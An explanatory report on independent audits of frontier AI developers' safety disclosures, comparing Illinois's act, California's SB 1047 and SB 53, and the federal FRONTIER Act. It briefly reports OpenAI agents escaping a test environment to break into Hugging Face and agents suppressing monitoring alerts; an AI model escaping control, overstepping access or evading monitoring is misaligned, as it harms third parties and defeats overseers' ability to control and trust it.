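# Independent audits of frontier AI developers' safety disclosures

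## What an independent audit of a safety disclosure is

In an independent audit of a safety disclosure, an outside party checks whether an AI developer did what it publicly said it would do to limit catastrophic risk, and signs a conclusion. The developers are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose ("frontier") models.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, uses "catastrophic" for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed materially to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control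 of its developer or user.

### What developers publish

A developer publishes most of what it tells the public about these risks in its safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". The company uses it to set out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, what result will count as crossing a threshold, and which protections it will then add. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls these if-then commitments: if a model can do a certain thing, the company takes a certain precaution. A framework also covers more ordinary corporate matters, such as who reviews the test results before a release, how staff guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model), and how the company responds to incidents. These procedural promises are probably the easiest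 to audit, because procedures tend to leave records.

Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and twelve had done so by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. Three elements recur in the American state bills and foreign rules compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS: a safety framework, public disclosure of it (often with redactions) and an assessment of the model's risks.

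The companion document is the transparency report, which a developer publishes when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* describes the Californian version, in which the developer summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers often include all this in a longer "system card" for the model. An auditor can compare what happened with both the framework, which is mostly a promise about future conduct, and the transparency report, which is mostly a claim about past conduct.

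### Why outsiders cannot check the promises

Suppose a company commits in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and to have a named executive read the results before release. The system card for the next model gives a score. A reader cannot tell from the score whether the engineers tested the released version or an earlier one, or whether the executive read the results before release. That information is in the company's logs and its employees' memories.

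Homewood and colleagues describe an information asymmetry between the people who carry out a framework and practically everyone else, possibly including board members, senior managers and employees on unrelated projects. Rival developers also lack this information, which matters because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released.

Redaction widens the gap, though the reasons for it are mostly defensible. Publishing the details of how a developer guards its model weights would help thieves, so California and Illinois let developers redact trade secrets and sensitive information. The public learns even less about models that stay inside the company, because the transparency report is due only at release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. One of the two models in the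 test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed in November partly concerns this gap. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were getting out. He also alleges that nobody knows the true extent of the company's violations because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responds that it has published detailed technical reports, as well as independent ones, since the incident. Some of Bonta's material comes from OpenAI itself, which reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

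### The parts of an attestation

Accountants address this kind of gap with an attestation, a signed conclusion by an independent practitioner on whether someone else's statement meets stated criteria.

A simple example from company accounts shows all the parts of an audit. A furniture maker reports that the unsold stock in its warehouse was worth $40 million on 31 December. The company's management is the *responsible party*, because it made the statement and answers for it. A bank considering a loan to the company is the *reader who relies on the report*, because it has money at stake but no access to the warehouse. The stock and its value are the *subject matter*. The *criteria* are the accounting rules for valuing stock, which, roughly, forbid a company to value goods at more than it can sell them for. The *auditor* collects *evidence* by watching the count, opening some of the boxes,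 comparing recorded costs with suppliers' invoices and checking January sale prices. The auditor then signs a *conclusion*, which the bank uses in deciding whether to lend.

When the audited company is a frontier developer instead of a furniture maker, its management is the responsible party, and the statement is that the company followed its framework over the past year. (Under the Illinois act, the auditor reports on compliance directly, so management need not put that statement in writing first.) The readers include the attorney general, customers who build products on the model, the company's own board, and members of the public who bear the risk but have no contract with the company. The evidence includes test logs, release approvals and interviews. The subject matter is conduct over a period, which is harder to examine than a warehouse on a given day because a test that nobody ran leaves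 nothing for the auditor to inspect.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a piece by an advocacy group, likens the new auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison fits most parts of an audit but fits the criteria poorly. People outside the audited company write the accounting rules, and its competitors must use them too. A frontier developer writes its own safety framework. Legislators have fixed the topics the framework must cover but left most of the content to the developer, so the auditor largely checks the developer against its own criteria. Two developers with very different tolerance for danger could therefore both receive a clean opinion, which is a conclusion without reservations. A developer could also make next year's audit easier by promising less in this year's framework.

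A developer that weakens its framework has to do so publicly, and the Illinois act requires it to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. Vagueness is probably the harder problem. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that it was worth accepting: companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with products, because mature risk management could take decades. Google DeepMind similarly described its first framework as exploratory. This is a reasonable case for publishing early, but an auditor can't test whether a developer has kept a commitment so vague that no conduct would break it.

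How much confidence an auditor's signature justifies also depends on how much work the auditor did, and auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the auditor states it positively, as in "the developer complied, in all material respects." Limited assurance is a lower level based on less work, and the auditor states it negatively, as in "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the developer had not complied." "Material" means large enough to matter to the people who rely on the report. Skipping a weapons test would be material, but filing a form a day late normally would not.

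### What the public gets under three regimes

A government that wants developers to manage catastrophic risk can require them only to publish safety disclosures, require a signed outside audit of those disclosures as well, or approve each model itself before release.

When disclosures are only published, the public gets the company's own account, minus the redactions. California works this way. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them because companies hold most of the technical expertise, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues value the arrangement largely for the information it produces, which should help legislators who do not yet know what to require. That is a real benefit, and the state's power to verify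 makes the regime more than an honour system. But a citizen who reads a framework on a company's website cannot tell whether any official has checked its claims.

An independent audit adds a signed conclusion to the safety documents a developer publishes. The auditor is an outsider who is entitled to see the unredacted versions and whose fee does not depend on the result. Illinois will require the auditor to describe and explain any material deviation from the requirements and to assess the developer's internal controls (the procedures meant to prevent or catch failures). The published audit report will also be redacted, and readers still will not see the evidence, but they will have the conclusion of a named person who has seen it and whose professional reputation is at stake. The law firm Cooley describes the change as one from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that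 the processes operate as intended. That fairly describes the aim, though an auditor who examines a sample of a year's decisions can provide only limited evidence that they do.

If AI models needed approval before release, as medicines do, a regulator would decide whether each one could go on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration generally wants studies of a drug's effects on predefined measures of health before approving it. Karnofsky doubted in 2024 that anyone could supply evidence of that quality on AI's catastrophic risks until models that clearly pose those risks exist.

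### Compliance, adequacy, evaluation and certification

People use "audit" for several kinds of work that answer different questions. The biological-weapons promise discussed earlier helps distinguish them.

A **compliance audit** checks whether the developer followed its framework and the law. This includes whether it ran the test before release and on the right version, scored the result by its own rule, and added the protections if the score crossed the threshold. An **adequacy assessment** judges whether the framework, if followed, keeps the risk acceptably low. The assessor considers whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the protections would stop a determined user. A developer can comply with a framework whose threshold is far too high, or breach a strict one without endangering anybody. For this reason, Homewood and colleagues distinguish the two and cover only compliance.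 Headlines can easily obscure the distinction, because readers are likely to take "audited" to mean "safe".

A **model evaluation** tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave, whereas a compliance audit examines the company. If a company promises in its framework to carry out evaluations, a compliance auditor has to check that they took place and that somebody acted on the results. Much of the outside scrutiny that developers have accepted so far is evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements that OpenAI announced with four research organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research will study whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is closer to an adequacy assessment. METR will examine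 alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. As described there, none of the four has the job of judging whether OpenAI followed its safety framework.

In a **certification**, an accredited body confirms that a company meets a published standard and issues a certificate. Anthropic, for example, is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard on information security. The company does not set the criteria it is judged by, but a standard written for every industry cannot cover what is specific to frontier AI. An ISO 27001 certificate is evidence about how well a company protects its information, including model weights, but not evidence that anyone ran the biological-weapons test.

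The meaning of "audit" is not settled. Homewood and colleagues use "review" for a check against standards that an organisation has set for itself and "audit" for a check against legal obligations. They add that audits are usually more formal and give more assurance. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had each promised outside checks on their own frameworks, which are compliance reviews under these definitions.

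### The position at the end of 2026

Illinois has the only American law that requires such an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* dates the start of the act to 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement to a year later, and Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed the act among the coming year's new laws on 30 November. (Cooley gives 2028 for the whole act, which is when the framework and audit duties begin.) New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's, requires no audit. California passed two laws in September on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would introduce independent audits, but none has become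 law, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

The rest is voluntary. In September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia joined a White House accord that includes independent external audits. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as a nonbinding pledge. OpenAI said its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

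There is dispute over how much such arrangements let outsiders see. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), even the best third-party assessments at the time lacked independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information, as is standard in older industries. OpenAI's agreements partly meet this need by giving assessors access to source code, training data and unreleased models where an evaluation requires it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for assessments of this kind and that it expects to deepen them.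 OpenAI agreed to the access voluntarily, and no statute fixes its extent.

No American law has yet required a frontier developer to have its safety framework audited, and none will before January 2028 unless Congress acts first.

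## How the duty to be audited has been written into law

Much of Illinois's audit clause had already appeared in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the main bill in Congress repeats it with changes. All three texts, for example, require the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel". They differ mainly in the standard the auditor measures the developer against, which companies need an auditor, who reads the full report and whether a careless auditor is penalized.

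### California's vetoed bill

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024. It covered any developer, regardless of revenue, that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From January 2026, each of these developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year.

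The bill required the auditor to check compliance with the whole section containing the audit clause, which went well beyond a duty to follow a published plan. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place, and they could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as a weapons attack with mass casualties. An auditor can find out from records whether a test took place, but experts would disagree about whether a risk was unreasonable, and the auditor would have had to take a position on that in a signed report. In effect, the legislators made an adequacy assessment part of a compliance audit. They made the rest of the job easier by requiring safety protocols specific enough for a third party to check.

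Auditors would have had to follow regulations from a state body, the Government Operations Agency, rather than methods set by their own profession. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve those regulations. The board would have had seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, as well as for industry and the open-source community. The agency would have had until January 2027 to issue the regulations, a year after the audit duty was to begin, so the first auditors might have had only the phrase "best practices for auditors" to guide them.

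The California Legislature also wanted management to give the attorney general a statement of compliance each year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed it, described how they had verified compliance, and assessed the risk that the protocol might be insufficient even if staff followed it. This is close to an ordinary attestation. Illinois legislators later kept the auditor requirement but dropped the executive's signature.

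SB 1047 is also the only one of the three texts under which the state could have fined an auditor. Auditors could not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in their reports, and the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for related violations from an auditor who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly. But the penalty provisions contain two wrong cross-references. The clause on auditors cites the paragraph that requires the developer to publish the report, when the ban on misrepresentation is in the next paragraph. The $50,000 cap on a first offence refers to an unrelated section on companies that operate large computing clusters. An auditor who lied would probably have been liable anyway, since a knowing lie is an intentional breach, but a defence lawyer could have used the errors to argue otherwise.

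The bill's large fines for developers applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. If a developer never hired an auditor but caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general would apparently have had to ask a court for an injunction or some other relief.

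Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so none of this took effect. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to work out how the state should regulate instead. It published its final report in June 2025.

### The audit clause that left SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, returned in 2025 with a narrower bill focused on disclosure. For most of that summer, the bill still required independent audits but postponed them to 2030. The delay would have given auditors several years to learn the work and placed little burden on developers in the meantime.

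Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 on 5 September 2025. The staff analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the Assembly's vote, lists the removal first among thirteen recent amendments, but does not identify who asked for it or give a reason. Other amendments in the same round suggest that the removal was part of a broader weakening of the bill. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They also replaced public risk assessments of models used inside the company with confidential summaries for the state.

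The letters that the analysts reprint only hint at who wanted the audit requirement removed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They thanked Wiener for improvements "over the last several weeks", so they had evidently been negotiating, and their remaining complaints do not include audits. This fits the theory that the removal was made at industry's request, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic supported the bill and preferred its disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its letter does not mention audits either.

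Both camps appealed to the views of the governor's experts on outside checking. Anthropic wrote that the working group had endorsed "trust but verify", and that SB 53 carried this out through disclosure. This is a generous reading. Disclosure gives the public something to verify, but somebody still has to verify it, and in the earlier draft only the annual auditor had that job and a right to be paid for it. Without the auditor, verification depends on the attorney general, employees willing to report their employer, and incident reports that the developer files about itself. New York's law has the same gap.

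The trade groups cited the working group on a different point, the size of the companies covered. Its members had warned that thresholds based on a developer's revenue could miss small firms with powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and catch large companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. Any legislator who requires an audit has to decide what size of company to cover, since a fixed annual cost is a far greater burden for a small firm than for a large one. Illinois and Congress have handled this differently.

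### What Illinois legislators put back

The Illinois General Assembly kept California's revenue threshold. The audit duty applies to a company that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first reaches that size, whichever is later.

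Every year such a developer must hire a third party to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section opens by requiring the developer to write, implement, *comply with* and publish a frontier AI framework. A company that breaks its own framework therefore also breaks Section 10, and the auditor has to look into it. The annual audit thus covers promises that a company once made voluntarily on its website.

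Section 10 holds a good deal besides the framework:

- The framework has to cover ten topics, which include capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.
- The developer has to publish its transparency reports.
- It has to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
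- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, although statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The rule on misleading statements will be awkward to audit because Section 10 does not limit it to formal documents, and executives also talk about safety in interviews, blog posts and testimony. An auditor who signs a conclusion on the whole section will have to decide which of these statements to check, and would be wise to list the ones checked.

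The audit does not cover duties set out in other sections, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (Section 15) and protecting whistleblowers (Section 20). On a literal reading, a developer could hide a serious incident from the state and still comply with everything the auditor examines. The auditor might detect this indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but the developer decides how much to promise in that description. SB 1047 put incident reporting in the audited section.

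It is unclear whether the Illinois legislators meant to leave incident reporting out of the audit. In a later provision about which federal laws can substitute for the Illinois act, they ask for a federal audit of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". They seem to have pictured an audit that includes incident reports.

Section 10 gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Because this access clause is one of the requirements under audit, the auditor can report a developer's refusal to provide documents as a deviation.

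A developer's duties to follow a published framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so on that date there will be no past year of conduct under the act to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It only requires the developer to publish the report, redacted where necessary, within 30 days of receiving it. If auditors take 2028 as their first period, the public may see no audit report before 2029.

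The Illinois General Assembly also gave no agency the power to write rules for auditors, a power California would have granted. Auditors must instead follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", have demonstrated competence, and have no financial interest in the developer. The state therefore did not have to write its own auditing standards before the first audit, but two auditors can do very different amounts of work and both claim to have complied with the act.

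The act fines only developers. A company that fails to have an audit or to comply with its own framework faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is negligible. The fine is therefore probably a weak reason to hire an auditor, although a public lawsuit for skipping an audit would do more harm by damaging the company's reputation. An auditor who signs a false report breaks no specific provision of the act and would be liable only under other law, such as fraud or contract law.

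SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request the unredacted audit report. Under the Illinois act, the developer sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency, and officials who request access get it subject to the same redactions. Yet the act also exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit.

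### Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act

The federal clause was originally stricter. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. It would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months to check compliance with their safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

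The bill on safety is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Trahan. In this version, the licensed organisations instead judge whether the very largest developers' frameworks and safeguards are adequate, at least every six months. Section 4(c) still requires a compliance audit, but it is annual, covers a wider group of companies, and does not need a licensed auditor. A practical advantage of this arrangement is that the compliance audit would fall due within a year of enactment, while the adequacy work could not start until the Commerce Department had written licensing rules and approved applicants.

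Section 4(c) of the federal bill applies to a developer that has passed the 10²⁶ threshold and that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test partly answers the Californian working group's objection. A laboratory that had spent billions over three years and taken in only $100 million would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois, though one with almost no sales would not need an audit under either. A retailer with enormous revenue and one experimental frontier model would probably have to hire an auditor in Illinois but not under the federal bill. Neither test covers a firm that trains a dangerous model cheaply and earns little. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

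The federal audit is narrower than the one in Illinois, because the auditor checks only whether the developer complies with its framework. Misleading public statements, late transparency reports and a refusal to open the files would violate the act but not the framework, so the auditor's conclusion would not cover them unless the framework did. However, the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so the auditor would measure a developer partly against rules that the government wrote. This addresses the chief weakness of auditing companies against their own promises, but how much it helps depends on how demanding the requirements turn out to be.

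The U.S. House of Representatives bill also gives the auditor "timely" access to records, personnel and systems, whereas the Illinois act mentions only materials. An auditor therefore has a clear right to interview the engineer who ran a test under the federal text, but only an arguable one in Illinois. The federal fines are also much larger, at up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that went a full year without the required audit could owe $365 million. Again, the fines apply only to developers. The bill forbids licensed organisations from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, and they can lose their licences, but no such rule covers the unlicensed auditor under section 4(c).

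| | SB 1047 (California) | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited against | The bill's own safety duties, including reasonable care | Section 10 of the act, including the developer's framework | The developer's framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Who may audit | A third party following best practices and state regulations | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The same as in Illinois |
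| Frequency | Yearly from January 2026 | Yearly from January 2028 | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment |
| Who sees the report | The public, redacted; the attorney general, in full on request | The public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general, all redacted | The public and the Justice Department, redacted; the Commerce Department, apparently in full |
| Penalty on the auditor | Up to $10 million for related violations | None | None |
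| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |

The most disputed part of the federal bill is section 9, which would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

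As introduced, the bill has no transition period for section 9, so the Illinois audit duty would lapse on enactment, while the federal duty could start up to a year later. If Congress passed the bill in December 2027, developers about to hire their first auditors could delay hiring them until the end of 2028. The Illinois act allows the state to recognise a federal law as equivalent, and a developer can then comply with the state act by complying with the federal law. Among other conditions, the federal law must require audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, so a law that required only disclosure would not qualify. This arrangement works only if Congress leaves the state law in force.

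### The arguments over a mandate

Audits have drawn less criticism than the question of who should require them. In September Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing, disclosure and transparency, according to Saxena. He thought that part of the debate could move quickly. Some of this support may be for audits in general and not for any particular bill. An audit against a framework that the company wrote itself, with a redacted report and a $1 million fine, is easier to endorse than the audit in SB 1047.

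The case for making audits compulsory rests mainly on competition. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a legal requirement, laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as their models became more powerful. Anthropic was defending disclosure, but its reasoning applies more strongly to audits, which cost money, take up engineers' time and can produce embarrassing findings. The audit pledge in the nonbinding White House accord is a current test of whether companies will keep voluntary audits under competitive pressure. No state or federal official can fine a company for breaking the accord by cancelling its audit or narrowing it until it finds nothing.

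Opponents of state rules worry first that companies' secrets will leak. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 warned that a state office holding summaries of companies' internal risk assessments would attract cybercriminals and foreign adversaries, and that transparency "could unintentionally make us less safe". Auditors see far more than summaries, so the drafters of the Illinois act and the federal bill let developers insist on review at their own premises, restrict note-taking and forbid auditors to remove materials. These rules protect developers' secrets, but they also give a reluctant developer ways to slow an auditor down.

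The same groups objected to heavy fines for paperwork errors and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Illinois legislators did not grant a correction period, but they require the auditor to report any material deviations and whether the developer has "substantially complied", so a trivial error alone shouldn't lead to an unfavorable report.

Differing state rules could also raise costs. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in added tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws of every kind, more than a hundred of which passed in 2025, so it is almost no guide to the cost of annually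 auditing a few very large companies. For those companies, the sensible worry is duplication. If five states each required an audit with a slightly different scope, a developer might need five reports on the same conduct. Illinois's equivalence provision would not help, because it recognises only federal law.

The speakers at a panel in Washington on 1 December, covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), disagreed less than their positions might suggest. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed a three-year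 freeze on state laws ("Three years is a lifetime in AI") and defended state power over matters such as deepfakes and children's safety online, but he thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. By his division, auditing catastrophic-risk controls would be a federal job.

Trahan has since moved towards Butler's position. On 19 November she released an outline that would make section 9 a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The same article raises the problem of who decides which law is more protective. On audits, a court could reasonably call either law stricter, because the Illinois auditor examines more of the developer's conduct, including its public statements, while the federal auditor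 has better access and the federal fines are much larger. Developers would probably commission a single audit broad enough to satisfy both laws, which is roughly what a national standard would have given them.

The November elections changed the bill's outlook by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Her version would add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of November. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse,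 and any new version would have to be introduced in the next Congress.

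## Choosing an auditor who is competent and independent

Developers covered by the Illinois act will choose their own auditors, but no existing profession has all the skills for the job. Accountants can check whether a company followed a procedure, but few could judge the quality of a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Most people with that expertise have worked for a developer or rely on developers for access.

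### The candidates

The large accounting firms know audit methods best. Their staff sample records, test internal controls, keep working papers that a reviewer can follow, and sign conclusions under professional attestation standards. When auditing a safety framework, they could establish whether the named executive approved a model before its release, or whether engineers ran a promised test on the version that customers received. They also have plenty of staff. Deloitte, the largest, reported about 470,000 employees and $70.5 billion in revenue for its 2025 financial year. One AI developer's fee would be a tiny share of that revenue, although it could matter a great deal to the partner in charge.

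An accountant working alone can't tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one. Evaluators get very different results from the same model depending on how skilfully they prompt it and which tools they give it, so a developer could run every promised test on schedule and learn little. The large accounting firms also do business with the developers. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to its whole staff. A reseller earns more when the product sells, so a damning audit report could reduce its income.

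Evaluation bodies have the skills that accountants lack. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers. Their researchers can rerun a developer's test, read transcripts of a model's behaviour and judge whether the test could have missed a dangerous ability. They have much less practice at giving a signed conclusion on a whole company's conduct over a year, including its approval records and incident procedures. The science is also unsettled. Huo (2026) reports open questions about the state of the field and its independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

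These bodies are also much smaller than the companies they examine. METR announced in 2024 that it would receive about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. Its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a company's models), according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is more than 2 percent of the grant, and METR could afford it only because OpenAI supplied the credits for free.

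Security auditors include penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission, and the firms that certify companies under ISO 27001. They could check most of what a framework promises about protecting model weights, for instance by trying to copy the weights out of the developer's network. The field is old and well staffed, so capacity is less of a problem than with any other kind of auditor. But security standards are mostly written with human attackers in mind, and an auditor used to looking for thieves and careless employees may not know how to check the controls on an AI agent that already has legitimate access to the company's systems. Security audits also don't cover capability thresholds.

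Specialist AI audit firms developed largely around discrimination and consumer protection. The well-known cases in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) are of this kind, such as a 2016 study by journalists of software that predicted reoffending, and Twitter's image-cropping tool, which favoured white faces. Outsiders could find those faults by comparing outputs across groups of people. Checking a developer's promise to test for weapons knowledge requires different experts, and most of these firms are too small to keep them on staff. Four trade groups that opposed a California audit bill called the AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but they were right that the sector had no agreed procedures and no professional body that could discipline its members.

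Law firms are the best qualified to interpret Section 10 of the Illinois act and interview witnesses, and they could handle the act's ban on misleading statements better than an engineer, but they can't test models. Lawyers also usually owe their duty to the client, and legal privilege lets the client keep the findings secret. After the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI published a summary in 2024 instead of the full report. A law firm would need quite different terms of engagement to sign a public audit.

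A mixed team is therefore the sensible choice for most developers, probably led by an accounting firm with evaluators and security testers under contract. The Illinois act permits this, but the lead auditor must sign for specialist work that he or she may not be able to check. A lead auditor who cannot check the work should at least have a second specialist review the most important technical findings.

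Specialists with no ties to the developer will be hard to find. METR and Apollo Research, for example, have agreed to assess parts of OpenAI's safety work. If OpenAI's framework relies on those assessments, the two organisations would be poor candidates to audit that part of it, because they would be reviewing their own conclusions. Every developer that hires an evaluator for its safety programme narrows its choice of auditors in the same way.

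### Competence tests in Illinois and California

In Illinois an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The law does not strictly require those experts to work on the audit, so a firm that once hired a consultant on model safety could claim to qualify. No agency checks the claim in advance. The Illinois General Assembly instead required the audit report to name the personnel and describe the method and the information reviewed, which lets readers judge the team's competence, but only after the audit is over.

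AB 1405, one of two California laws of September 2026 that deal directly with auditors, sets up a public registry. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit. Applicants have to prove little under the statute's text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They file contact details, any certifications, a description of their services in at most 500 words, and an operating procedure that names the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The Government Operations Agency runs the registry and must post a notice that registration is not an endorsement. A developer will therefore mainly learn from the registry which auditors are in the market and how they describe themselves.

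Most of the substantive requirements apply after registration. The people on an audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, including any specialist expertise. This suits mixed teams, and it is stricter than Illinois's wording because it applies to the specific audit. The auditor must also keep the supporting documents for ten years and describe any gaps in the evidence or access it had. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards, which gives accounting firms an advantage over evaluators, who have no such standards.

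AB 1405 may also apply to Illinois audits. It covers any audit of the controls that a company needs in order to comply with "state law", and California's SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. An auditor who tests those controls in San Francisco for an Illinois report is therefore testing controls that California law also requires. AB 1405 exempts audits required by any other statute that becomes operative before its "effective dates", but the drafters did not make clear which dates they meant or whether they had other states' statutes in mind. Auditors with Californian clients would be wise to register anyway.

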